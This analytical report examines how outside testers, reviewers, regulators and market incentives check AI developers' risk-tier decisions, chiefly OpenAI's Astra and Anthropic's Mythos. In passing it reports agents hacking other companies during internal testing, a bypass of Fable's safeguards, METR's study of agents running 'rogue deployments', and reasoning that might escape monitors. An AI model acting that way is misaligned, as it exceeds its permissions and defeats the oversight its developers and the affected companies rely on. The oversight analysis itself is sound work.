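Testers have a harder time working around missing reasoning. The UK institute found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. Without these summaries, testers have trouble telling why a model failed. Apollo could not see any of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5.

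Even full access to written reasoning may become less useful if models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. The institute estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's figure, and it made no claim about whether Astra would evade a monitor.

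Readers usually learn of these tests through the developer's summary, which can leave out important details. In its system card, OpenAI lists browsers among the products in which Astra found and exploited zero-days during Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the browser's content sandbox was disabled for the test. This layer confines an attack to one part of the program, so an attacker would need another flaw to escape it in an ordinary browser. Irregular concluded that misuse of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but it did not say whether the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold, which OpenAI alone decided.

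### Reviewing the argument

METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research is the best-documented example of a check on the reasoning itself. It began on March 6, 2026, after Opus 4.6 was already public. Anthropic gave a small METR team an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and the survey questions with details of the follow-up. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

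METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14, and two versions of the review on April 27. One version addressed the report as it stood, and the other assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. The second version omits the objection about the missing survey answer and a smaller one about the word "modest". The survey had asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher given modest improvements to its scaffolding. Anthropic left that word out of its report, which made the employees' answers sound slightly more reassuring than they were.

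METR and Anthropic had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, could also veto publication. It made no redactions. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and could say publicly at any point during the review that it was under way. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact information but not veto publication.

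The veto was less dangerous because the reviewers were allowed to announce the review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of reviews would be critical and that a company vetoes half of the critical ones and no others. Of every 100 reviews, 85 would be published and 15 of those, or about 18%, would be critical, so anyone who counted only published reviews would underestimate the problems. But if readers know that a review has started and it never appears, they can guess why, and the company has less to gain from a veto.

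METR worked under somewhat different terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside these companies could set up a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. But a company could withdraw silently any time before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left.

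METR discloses the other compromises. It let the companies redact or anonymize information about themselves, and noted this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. The report covers companies over a period of time, so it can cover models that nobody outside has seen, but METR doesn't check the determination for any particular release.

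A review also covers only what the reviewer agreed to look at. METR (2026) received the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 for an earlier review. METR's review of automated research did not assess the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. One of those sections contained the verdict on known weapons, which Anthropic later revised because of the eleven-month gap in its filters. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

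METR might not have caught the problem even if it had reviewed those sections. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, and a reviewer who works mainly from the developer's account can't easily find what the developer has missed. An inspector with the right to examine the systems directly would have had a better chance. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not.

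### Reading the public documents

Readers of a developer's published documents can check a determination without permission or a confidentiality agreement. However, they see the least evidence of any outside group, and usually not before the day of release. They are best at checking whether the developer did what it promised in writing.

The most detailed example concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, along with a discussion of its risks. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the discussion came too late. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish one when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, and also within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

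The argument about public deployment is the stronger of the two. By April 7, many of Anthropic's launch partners, who included Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic's system card implies that the April release counted as public, although it too was limited to selected organizations. The post's author sees no principled reason to count one limited release as public and not the other. Anthropic could answer that a model becomes public when the company announces it, but an announcement doesn't change what people who already have the model can do with it.

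The 30-day rule is harder to apply. Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 42 days before it published the discussion. But the 30 days run from the company's own determination, and the policy set no deadline for making one. If Anthropic made its determination in the second week of March or later, it published in time. It may also never have had to make a determination, since it judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the policy did not explain what would count as significant.

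The author thinks Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment and is unsure about the 30-day rule. The post contains no reply from Anthropic, so the author had to guess at the company's defence. On the published wording, the complaint about public deployment is persuasive but not conclusive, because the policy never defined the term. Outsiders can't establish that a company broke a rule if the company alone decides what the rule's main term means. The 2025 dispute over whether Opus 4 had "reached" ASL-3 depended on a similar gap in the definitions.

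Developers could make outside checking easier. Anthropic (2026) recommends in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments from June, that a reader of the public version of a risk report be able to reach a similar conclusion to someone with all the developer's information. Anthropic's own February report fell somewhat short of that standard. METR found that the private material it received was meaningful evidence of lower risk, so a careful reader without that material should have been more worried than METR was.

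### What the law requires

Three laws now make parts of this voluntary system mandatory. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The table summarizes what each law requires of the largest developers.

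| Law | Disclosure relevant to tiers | False or misleading statements | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A public framework that explains the developer's capability thresholds; with each new frontier model, a public summary of the risk assessment and of outside evaluators' part in it | Prohibited if materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework; exempt if reasonable and made in good faith | $1 million per violation |
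| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same as California's | The attorney general can sue over false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | For companies that sign the code, a framework and a report on each model for the Commission's AI Office, with the reasons for accepting the remaining risk; public summaries where necessary | Finable if a company gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

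Under all three laws, a developer writes its own thresholds for the risk tiers and must then explain and apply them. In California, a large developer can be fined just for failing to follow its published framework, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary.

Whether California can enforce a promise therefore depends partly on which document contains it. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is the one California's law requires, and uses the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The 2025 commitment to halt development of a Critical model appears in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke that commitment, California probably could not fine it for failing to follow the Frontier Governance Framework, though the state might still act if OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic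 risk.

Rules against false statements are easier to enforce for some determinations than for others. If a developer announces that a model is below a threshold, California's attorney general could compare that claim with the company's internal test results. A statement that the company can't rule out a capability is much harder to disprove, because the attorney general would have to show that the company had enough evidence to rule it out and knew that, or should have known. The California rule covers more than claims of safety, so a developer that knowingly exaggerated a danger could also break it. But both OpenAI and Anthropic leave room for judgment in their determinations, and the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith protects most honest judgments, including wrong ones.

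The European code gives regulators more information. Companies that sign it agree to give the AI Office a report on each covered model by about the time they put it on the market. They must also generally involve independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. In its framework, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could foreseeably undermine that justification. It will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers no update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, an exception that could apply often at the current pace of releases.

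For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European penalty would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. A $1 million fine is unlikely to influence a decision about a major release, but a public finding that the company had misled people might.

### The Commission's first inquiries

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand evaluations of general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, wherever the providers are based. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer therefore can't avoid scrutiny by keeping the evidence for a risk tier to itself.

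The Commission first sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, August 26, 2026). By mid-October, the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, which happened during internal testing (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Some think the Act's research exemption applies.

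*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations into the agents' attacks on Hugging Face and three other companies could open that month. Nobody has reported an investigation into whether a company put a model in the wrong tier. The incidents could still lead the Commission to examine tier decisions, because the models did things their developers had not expected when setting the safeguards.

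### Could a check overturn a verdict before release?

Outside testers have the best chance of checking a determination, mainly when a developer has put a model in too low a tier. A single working demonstration can refute the claim that a model lacks an ability. If Irregular had received a model that OpenAI rated High and had seen it break into several fully hardened systems unaided, OpenAI would have had trouble defending the rating.

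It is harder for outsiders to show that a rating is too high than that it is too low. A model's failure on a test is only weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability, and a developer that assigns a high rating as a precaution hasn't claimed that the model has one. In biology, showing that a rating is too low is also hard, because outsiders would have to rely on proxies, as OpenAI does.

Outside reviewers could show before release that a determination lacks support, but so far they have tended to do their reviews after release. METR finished its review of the Opus 4.6 determination more than two months after the model's release, and relied partly on evidence from public use that a reviewer working before release would not have had.

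Readers had no time to check Astra's system card before the release, because OpenAI published it the same day. The preliminary announcement, 27 days earlier, contained no scores. Regulators faced a similar problem. The Commission can restrict a model, but European law doesn't make developers wait for its approval before release, and the penalties in California and New York apply only after a violation.

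Anthropic has proposed that US law give outside evaluators access to unredacted reports and the most capable models, and let them publish their concerns as long as they leave out confidential details. If an evaluator had too little time or access for a sound evaluation, a government agency could seek to fine the developer or ban it from further releases. But the evaluators' required public review would cover the developer's latest risk report, which might be up to six months old. Between reviews, the developer could still release a more capable model with a system card that contained only its own determination.

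## What does a developer gain or lose by announcing a high tier?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent English, but withheld the full version. It feared people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released GPT-2 in stages, starting that month with a version that had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and ending in November with the full version, which had 1.5 billion. By then two computer science graduates had published their own replica, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

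The argument about GPT-2 was much like today's, although risk tiers did not exist yet. OpenAI's 2019 warning that the model could be misused drew wide press coverage, and critics accused the company of seeking the attention. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm a month later, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The timing is equally consistent with a publicity motive and an honest warning.

Later releases suggest that OpenAI was wrong that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but partly right that language models would be misused. In 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. In May 2024 it reported shutting down five covert influence operations that had used its later models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience from them. The prediction about GPT-2 could be tested because OpenAI eventually let anyone download the whole model. Predictions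 about high-tier models are harder to test because developers now release these models with safeguards. If nothing terrible follows, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may never have existed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within weeks, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

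Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

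Anthropic's decision was not a tier determination. Its policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking. A reply to the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the model's system card, in which Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic therefore couldn't cite a rule that required the decision, which left more room for speculation about its motives.

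### The charge of marketing

Thomas Germain of the BBC raised the charge that the warning was marketing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected on more technical grounds that Anthropic had not published rates of false positives, which are reported flaws that turn out not to be real. A scanner that reports 10,000 flaws, 9,000 of them false, finds no more real flaws than one that correctly reports 1,000, and somebody has to check the 9,000 false reports.

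Outsiders could verify little at first, because Anthropic withheld the details of unpatched flaws. For many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The code doesn't reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match what it wrote in April. A match would show that Anthropic didn't invent the discovery afterwards, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

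The suspicion extends to safety documents in general. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls alarming accounts of this kind "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example is the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI described the model's cunning without mentioning the human prompts and interventions that had helped it. The omission is documented, but the magazine is inferring that OpenAI's motive was publicity.

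Anthropic also had a commercial interest in people worrying about cyberattacks, though its warning could still be right. In the May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), it warned that attacks on flawed software could soon become much cheaper, and in the same post it promoted Claude Security, a tool that scans business customers' code with Anthropic's public models.

The main reply is that withholding a product is an expensive way to advertise it. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, an episode made for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin (2026) noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months with a weaker model. He thought releasing Mythos would probably push it into the hundreds of billions.

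Wiblin doesn't show how he reached that estimate, and the real cost could be far smaller. Anthropic released a version with safeguards about nine weeks later, so it gave up nine weeks of sales. The delay cost about $29 billion if an immediate release would have raised annualized revenue from $30 billion to $200 billion, but only $1.7 billion if it would have added $10 billion in annualized revenue.

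Even that may overstate the loss. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reported that customer demand had strained Anthropic's supply of computing power. A company without spare chips that withholds a new model loses only the difference between what the new model and the old ones would earn on the same chips. And if Mythos wasn't ready for general release in April, as some sceptics suspect, Anthropic gave up very little by withholding it. Anthropic's annualized revenue still reached $47 billion by the end of May.

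Anthropic's delay in selling the model is some evidence of real concern, because the company could have published the same frightening results and put the model on sale the same day, which would have brought both attention and money. Nobody outside the company can say how much money it gave up by waiting.

### What tests and later events showed

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* broadly supported the claim of a large advance. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish the institute's 32-step network attack, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. A gap that large would arise by luck about one time in ten, so the average progress is better evidence.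 Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had network access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports stronger May results from the institute. A newer version of the model finished the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

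According to a widely repeated figure reported by Wiblin, Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran this test on an imitation of Firefox that lacked critical defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. The original comparison is accurate, but a reader who sees only the 72% figure will think Mythos could break into an ordinary copy of Firefox most of the time.

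Anthropic's May update partly answered Khlaaf. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were in fact high or critical. So false positives were fairly rare among the checked findings, but more than a third of the checked findings were either false or less serious than the model had said.

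The software's maintainers often judged the findings less serious than the model did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. The ledger listed 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings and confirmed one vulnerability.

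Garrity doubts Anthropic's latest claim that 91.4% of checked findings are real, because withdrawals outnumber fixes. That comparison is a little unfair, since rejecting a bad report usually takes less time than repairing a real flaw, and 2,096 reports were still waiting for a confirmed fix. Withdrawals make up 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, roughly what one would expect if 91.4% were real. But some of the waiting reports will presumably be withdrawn too, so the final share of real findings could be lower.

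Other results are more favorable. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Garrity also considers such models very useful for finding flaws. The capability was therefore real, but the early publicity overstated how severe and settled the findings were.

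Mythos Preview's hacking ability was also less exclusive than the publicity implied. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded the institute's forecast, in which hacking ability doubled every 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack twice and Mythos Preview three times, a difference that is not statistically significant. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, which weakens the case that general release of such a model would have been a disaster, although the two companies' safeguards may have differed.

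In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the critic Gary Marcus mocked how quickly a model "too dangerous to release" went on sale. He observed that two months after the panic, the world had not ended and Anthropic had simply added guardrails. But Anthropic had already said in April that it wanted to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards. It called the guarded version Claude Fable 5 and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted organizations.

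The timing of Fable 5's release is harder to explain. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic has since said that it and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the safeguards must have been nearly finished on June 2. Either the June 2 statement was out of date or Anthropic accepted weaker safeguards than it had described.

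### Investors

The commercial calendar gives suspicious readers plenty of material.

| Date in 2026 | Models and access | Money |
|---|---|---|
| April 6–7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Annualized revenue of $30 billion becomes public |
| Late May | Anthropic reports more than 10,000 serious flaws | $65 billion funding round at a valuation of about $965 billion |
| June 1–2 | About 150 more organizations get access | Confidential draft of the share-sale prospectus |
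| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launch | |
| October | Wider access for verified security teams | Public prospectus |
| November 19 | | Shares go on sale to the public |

Anthropic (2026) announced the confidential filing one day before it expanded access to Mythos. In November it sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

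Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement. But revenue had already more than tripled in the quarter before the announcement, which would have raised the valuation even without a warning about the model's risks. Anthropic had so many releases and financial events in eight months that almost any announcement would have come close to a financial event. The dates show that Anthropic had investors to impress throughout the period, but they don't show why it issued the warning.

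Anthropic's statements to investors are more informative. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic is either alarmed or using fear to sell itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the passages on existential risk brief and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If that reading is right, Anthropic judged that fear would not sell shares, which counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory.

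Investors also have reasons to dislike a high tier. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Investors can take a warning as evidence that a model is powerful, but also that its developer may not be able to sell it.

### Governments

Critics disagree about what developers want from regulators. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from discrimination, deepfakes and other existing harms. He points out that in 2023 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's language about extinction and moments later praised its voluntary rules. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, introducing an article on executives' warnings, similarly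 argues that such warnings hold off regulators. Von der Leyen's words are on record, but critics are inferring that companies chose the message for this effect, and Kayser-Bril himself doubts that they agreed on it in secret.

The Mythos warning seems to have had the opposite effect. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the warning appeared to make the Trump administration reconsider its stance on AI regulation. Regulation could arguably still help a large developer, which can afford compliance more easily than a small rival can. But it is very hard to test the theory that warnings serve the industry whether they prevent regulation or provoke it.

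Government attention hurt Anthropic within weeks. On June 12, US officials ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, three days after the launch (Burns, *US export control directive forces Anthropic to disable Fable 5*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards.

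Nobody has established that Anthropic's warnings led to the order, but a company that tells the government its models matter to national security makes such an order easier to justify. Anthropic now had reason to stress how ordinary the demonstrated ability was, and it said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws. The April announcement concerned much harder flaws, so the two statements don't contradict each other, but the company's emphasis had changed with its interests. The government later lifted the controls, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

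Announcing a high tier may also help a developer after an accident, because the developer can say that it warned the public and took precautions. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would favour the developer too. But the announcement could hurt the developer in court, because it would show that the developer knew of the danger when it released the model. Both effects are inferences from how liability generally works, and no case involving a risk tier has yet tested them.

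### Customers and delay

Developers complain openly about the drawbacks of safeguards, so these are better documented than most of the benefits of warning. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and said this carried "real costs for us with customers". OpenAI's monitoring of Astra added about a fifth to the computing power used for the work it covered.

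Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on September 2, OpenAI was warning that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work. Anthropic, which was closer to selling shares than OpenAI, was promising that its new models would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biological questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions related to cybersecurity. Fewer interruptions could mean weaker protection, or filters that had become better at telling a medical student from a terrorist. The percentages don't show which, but the promise shows that Anthropic thought customers would welcome the change.

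The other main loss is time. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. A developer that finds evidence of a higher tier late in such a short schedule must either postpone the launch or rush the safeguards. If it postpones, a rival can take its customers.

These pressures vary with the tier. Once OpenAI had built its biological safeguards, calling another model High added little burden, so even a small benefit in publicity or reputation could make it worthwhile. A verdict that stops a training run imposes a far greater burden. We should therefore worry more about overstatement where a tier adds few new duties, and more about understatement where it adds many. This is an inference from the incentives and gives no reason to think that a particular verdict is dishonest.

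### Changing the rules near a crossing

A developer can report its test results accurately and still avoid the burdens of a threshold by changing what the threshold means or requires. Anthropic has made several such changes shortly before important releases.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections as a precaution. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Before the change, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained that its threat model involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across the board) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the model.

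The explanation is reasonable if a thief keeps the model private, but less so if the thief publishes it, since a single leak would also give many people an unguarded model. Anthropic may have judged such a leak unlikely. It is also unknown whether the company could have met the older standard in time, so the claim that it changed the rule to release Opus 4 remains an inference.

Six weeks before that change, Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to define each safety level in advance. It said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is a fair point about the science, but the new promise is easier to keep. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that a commitment means little if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic replied that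 changes go through its board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The rewording of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, came on May 26, 2026, two weeks before the launch of Mythos 5. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* says the old version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new one, a model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could complete the whole process from design to use without recruiting one. The policy now also gives hundreds as an example of "a small number" and requires that the weapon be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

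Anthropic said the new wording clarified what it had always meant. It argued that its past reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. But that would also be true if it had raised the threshold, since any model below a lower threshold is also below a higher one. To rule that out, Anthropic would need to show that any model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one. A model that greatly helped an expert team without replacing its missing specialist might have crossed only the old threshold. Anthropic could settle the matter by reporting, for a while, whether new models cross the threshold under each wording.

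Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research on July 8, a week before the cut-off date for its August Risk Report. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI merely keeps the overall pace of progress steady, for example by doubling a rate that would otherwise have halved because the easy discoveries had run out. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and steady progress is not accelerating. As with CB-2, the reason is coherent, but the change makes the threshold harder to cross.

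Timing alone proves little here too. Few people argue about a threshold's exact wording until models approach it, so even a scrupulous developer would do most of its clarifying then. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence. In 2026 Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and July and CB-2 in May, each time choosing a definition that is harder for a model to meet. If honest clarifications were equally likely to go either way, all three would go this way one time in eight, which is a reason for suspicion but far from proof. Anthropic also tightened other parts of the policy in the same months, for example by letting its trust request outside reviews.

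OpenAI offers a partial contrast. It was rewriting its framework when Astra approached the Critical tier and could have used the rewrite to move the threshold, but it judged the model by the 2025 definition.

### When rivals do not wait

Both companies' rules account for competition. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it promises to share information showing that it remains more protective than the other developer.

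This follows from the decision rule for precautionary safeguards. In the earlier example, safeguards that cost $50 million and prevented half of a $10 billion loss were clearly worthwhile at a 20% chance of the capability, because their expected benefit was $1 billion. If 95% of the attackers they stop could switch to a rival's unguarded model, the safeguards would prevent only 2.5% of the loss, and the expected benefit would fall to $50 million, equal to their cost.

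The clause's weakness is that OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival has crossed the threshold and how well the rival's safeguards work. If several developers adopted the same clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them, because each would only have to stay more protective than the least careful company. OpenAI does have to acknowledge publicly that it is using the clause, so its critics would know when to object.

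In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

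Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a commitment to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that meets its research threshold, in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that case, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

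Neither condition covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it has not promised to. The temptation to continue would be greatest in such a race, and Anthropic would say that one company pausing by itself would also do the least good there. The commitments also depend on Anthropic's own finding that a model is highly capable, so a finding that would alarm the public could also oblige the company to wait.

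## What evidence would separate real uncertainty from signalling?

In spring 2026, Sam Altman called Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos "fear-based marketing". By early May, he had announced that OpenAI would offer GPT-5.5-Cyber only "to critical cyber defenders" (The Machine Herald, 2026). Altman may have come to share Anthropic's worry, or OpenAI may have noticed how much attention the restrictions had attracted. Either would explain the announcement, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

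The charge of marketing also combines three separate questions: whether the claim about the model is true, whether the developer believes it, and whether the developer published it to influence an audience. A developer can sincerely give a warning that turns out to be wrong, or exaggerate what it believes and turn out to be right by luck. It can also believe a true warning but publish it because it expects investors to like it.

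The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra are evidence that OpenAI's claim was true, and the company's decision to pause internal work is evidence that it believed the claim. Its motive for publishing the claim is harder to observe. OpenAI gave its August 7 warning to a news outlet first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That choice is consistent with wanting publicity or wanting security teams to hear the warning.

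### Costly signals and cheap talk

Employers have a similar problem when they can't tell able applicants from less able ones. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed how education could reveal ability even if it taught nothing useful. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers 1. A unit of education costs a less able worker 1 but an able worker only 0.5, because able workers find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement therefore raises a worker's pay by 1, which is less than the education costs a less able worker if *y* is more than 1, but more than it costs an able worker if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups.

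The sorting works only because education costs the two groups different amounts. A delayed release is less straightforward, since it costs a candid developer the same sales as a strategic one that is exaggerating the danger. But the two expect different things in return. Both get attention, and only the candid developer thinks that the delay also prevents harm. Let *D* be the value of the lost sales, *A* the value of the attention, and *S* the value that the candid developer puts on the harm it expects to prevent. The strategic developer delays if *D* is less than *A*, and the candid one delays if *D* is less than *A* + *S*. The delay distinguishes them when

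*A* < *D* < *A* + *S*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer that is only signalling would accept a delay costing up to $1 billion (*A*), and one with real concern would accept up to $3 billion (*S*). A $2 billion delay is then good evidence of real concern, because only the concerned developer would accept it, while a $500 million delay is no evidence because both would.

CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has applied the idea of costly signals to AI policy, including companies' decisions about releasing language models. It defines them as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down, and it describes four kinds, drawing on academic work about signalling. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes that much of that work concerns international conflict, where a failure to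 send credible signals can end in war.

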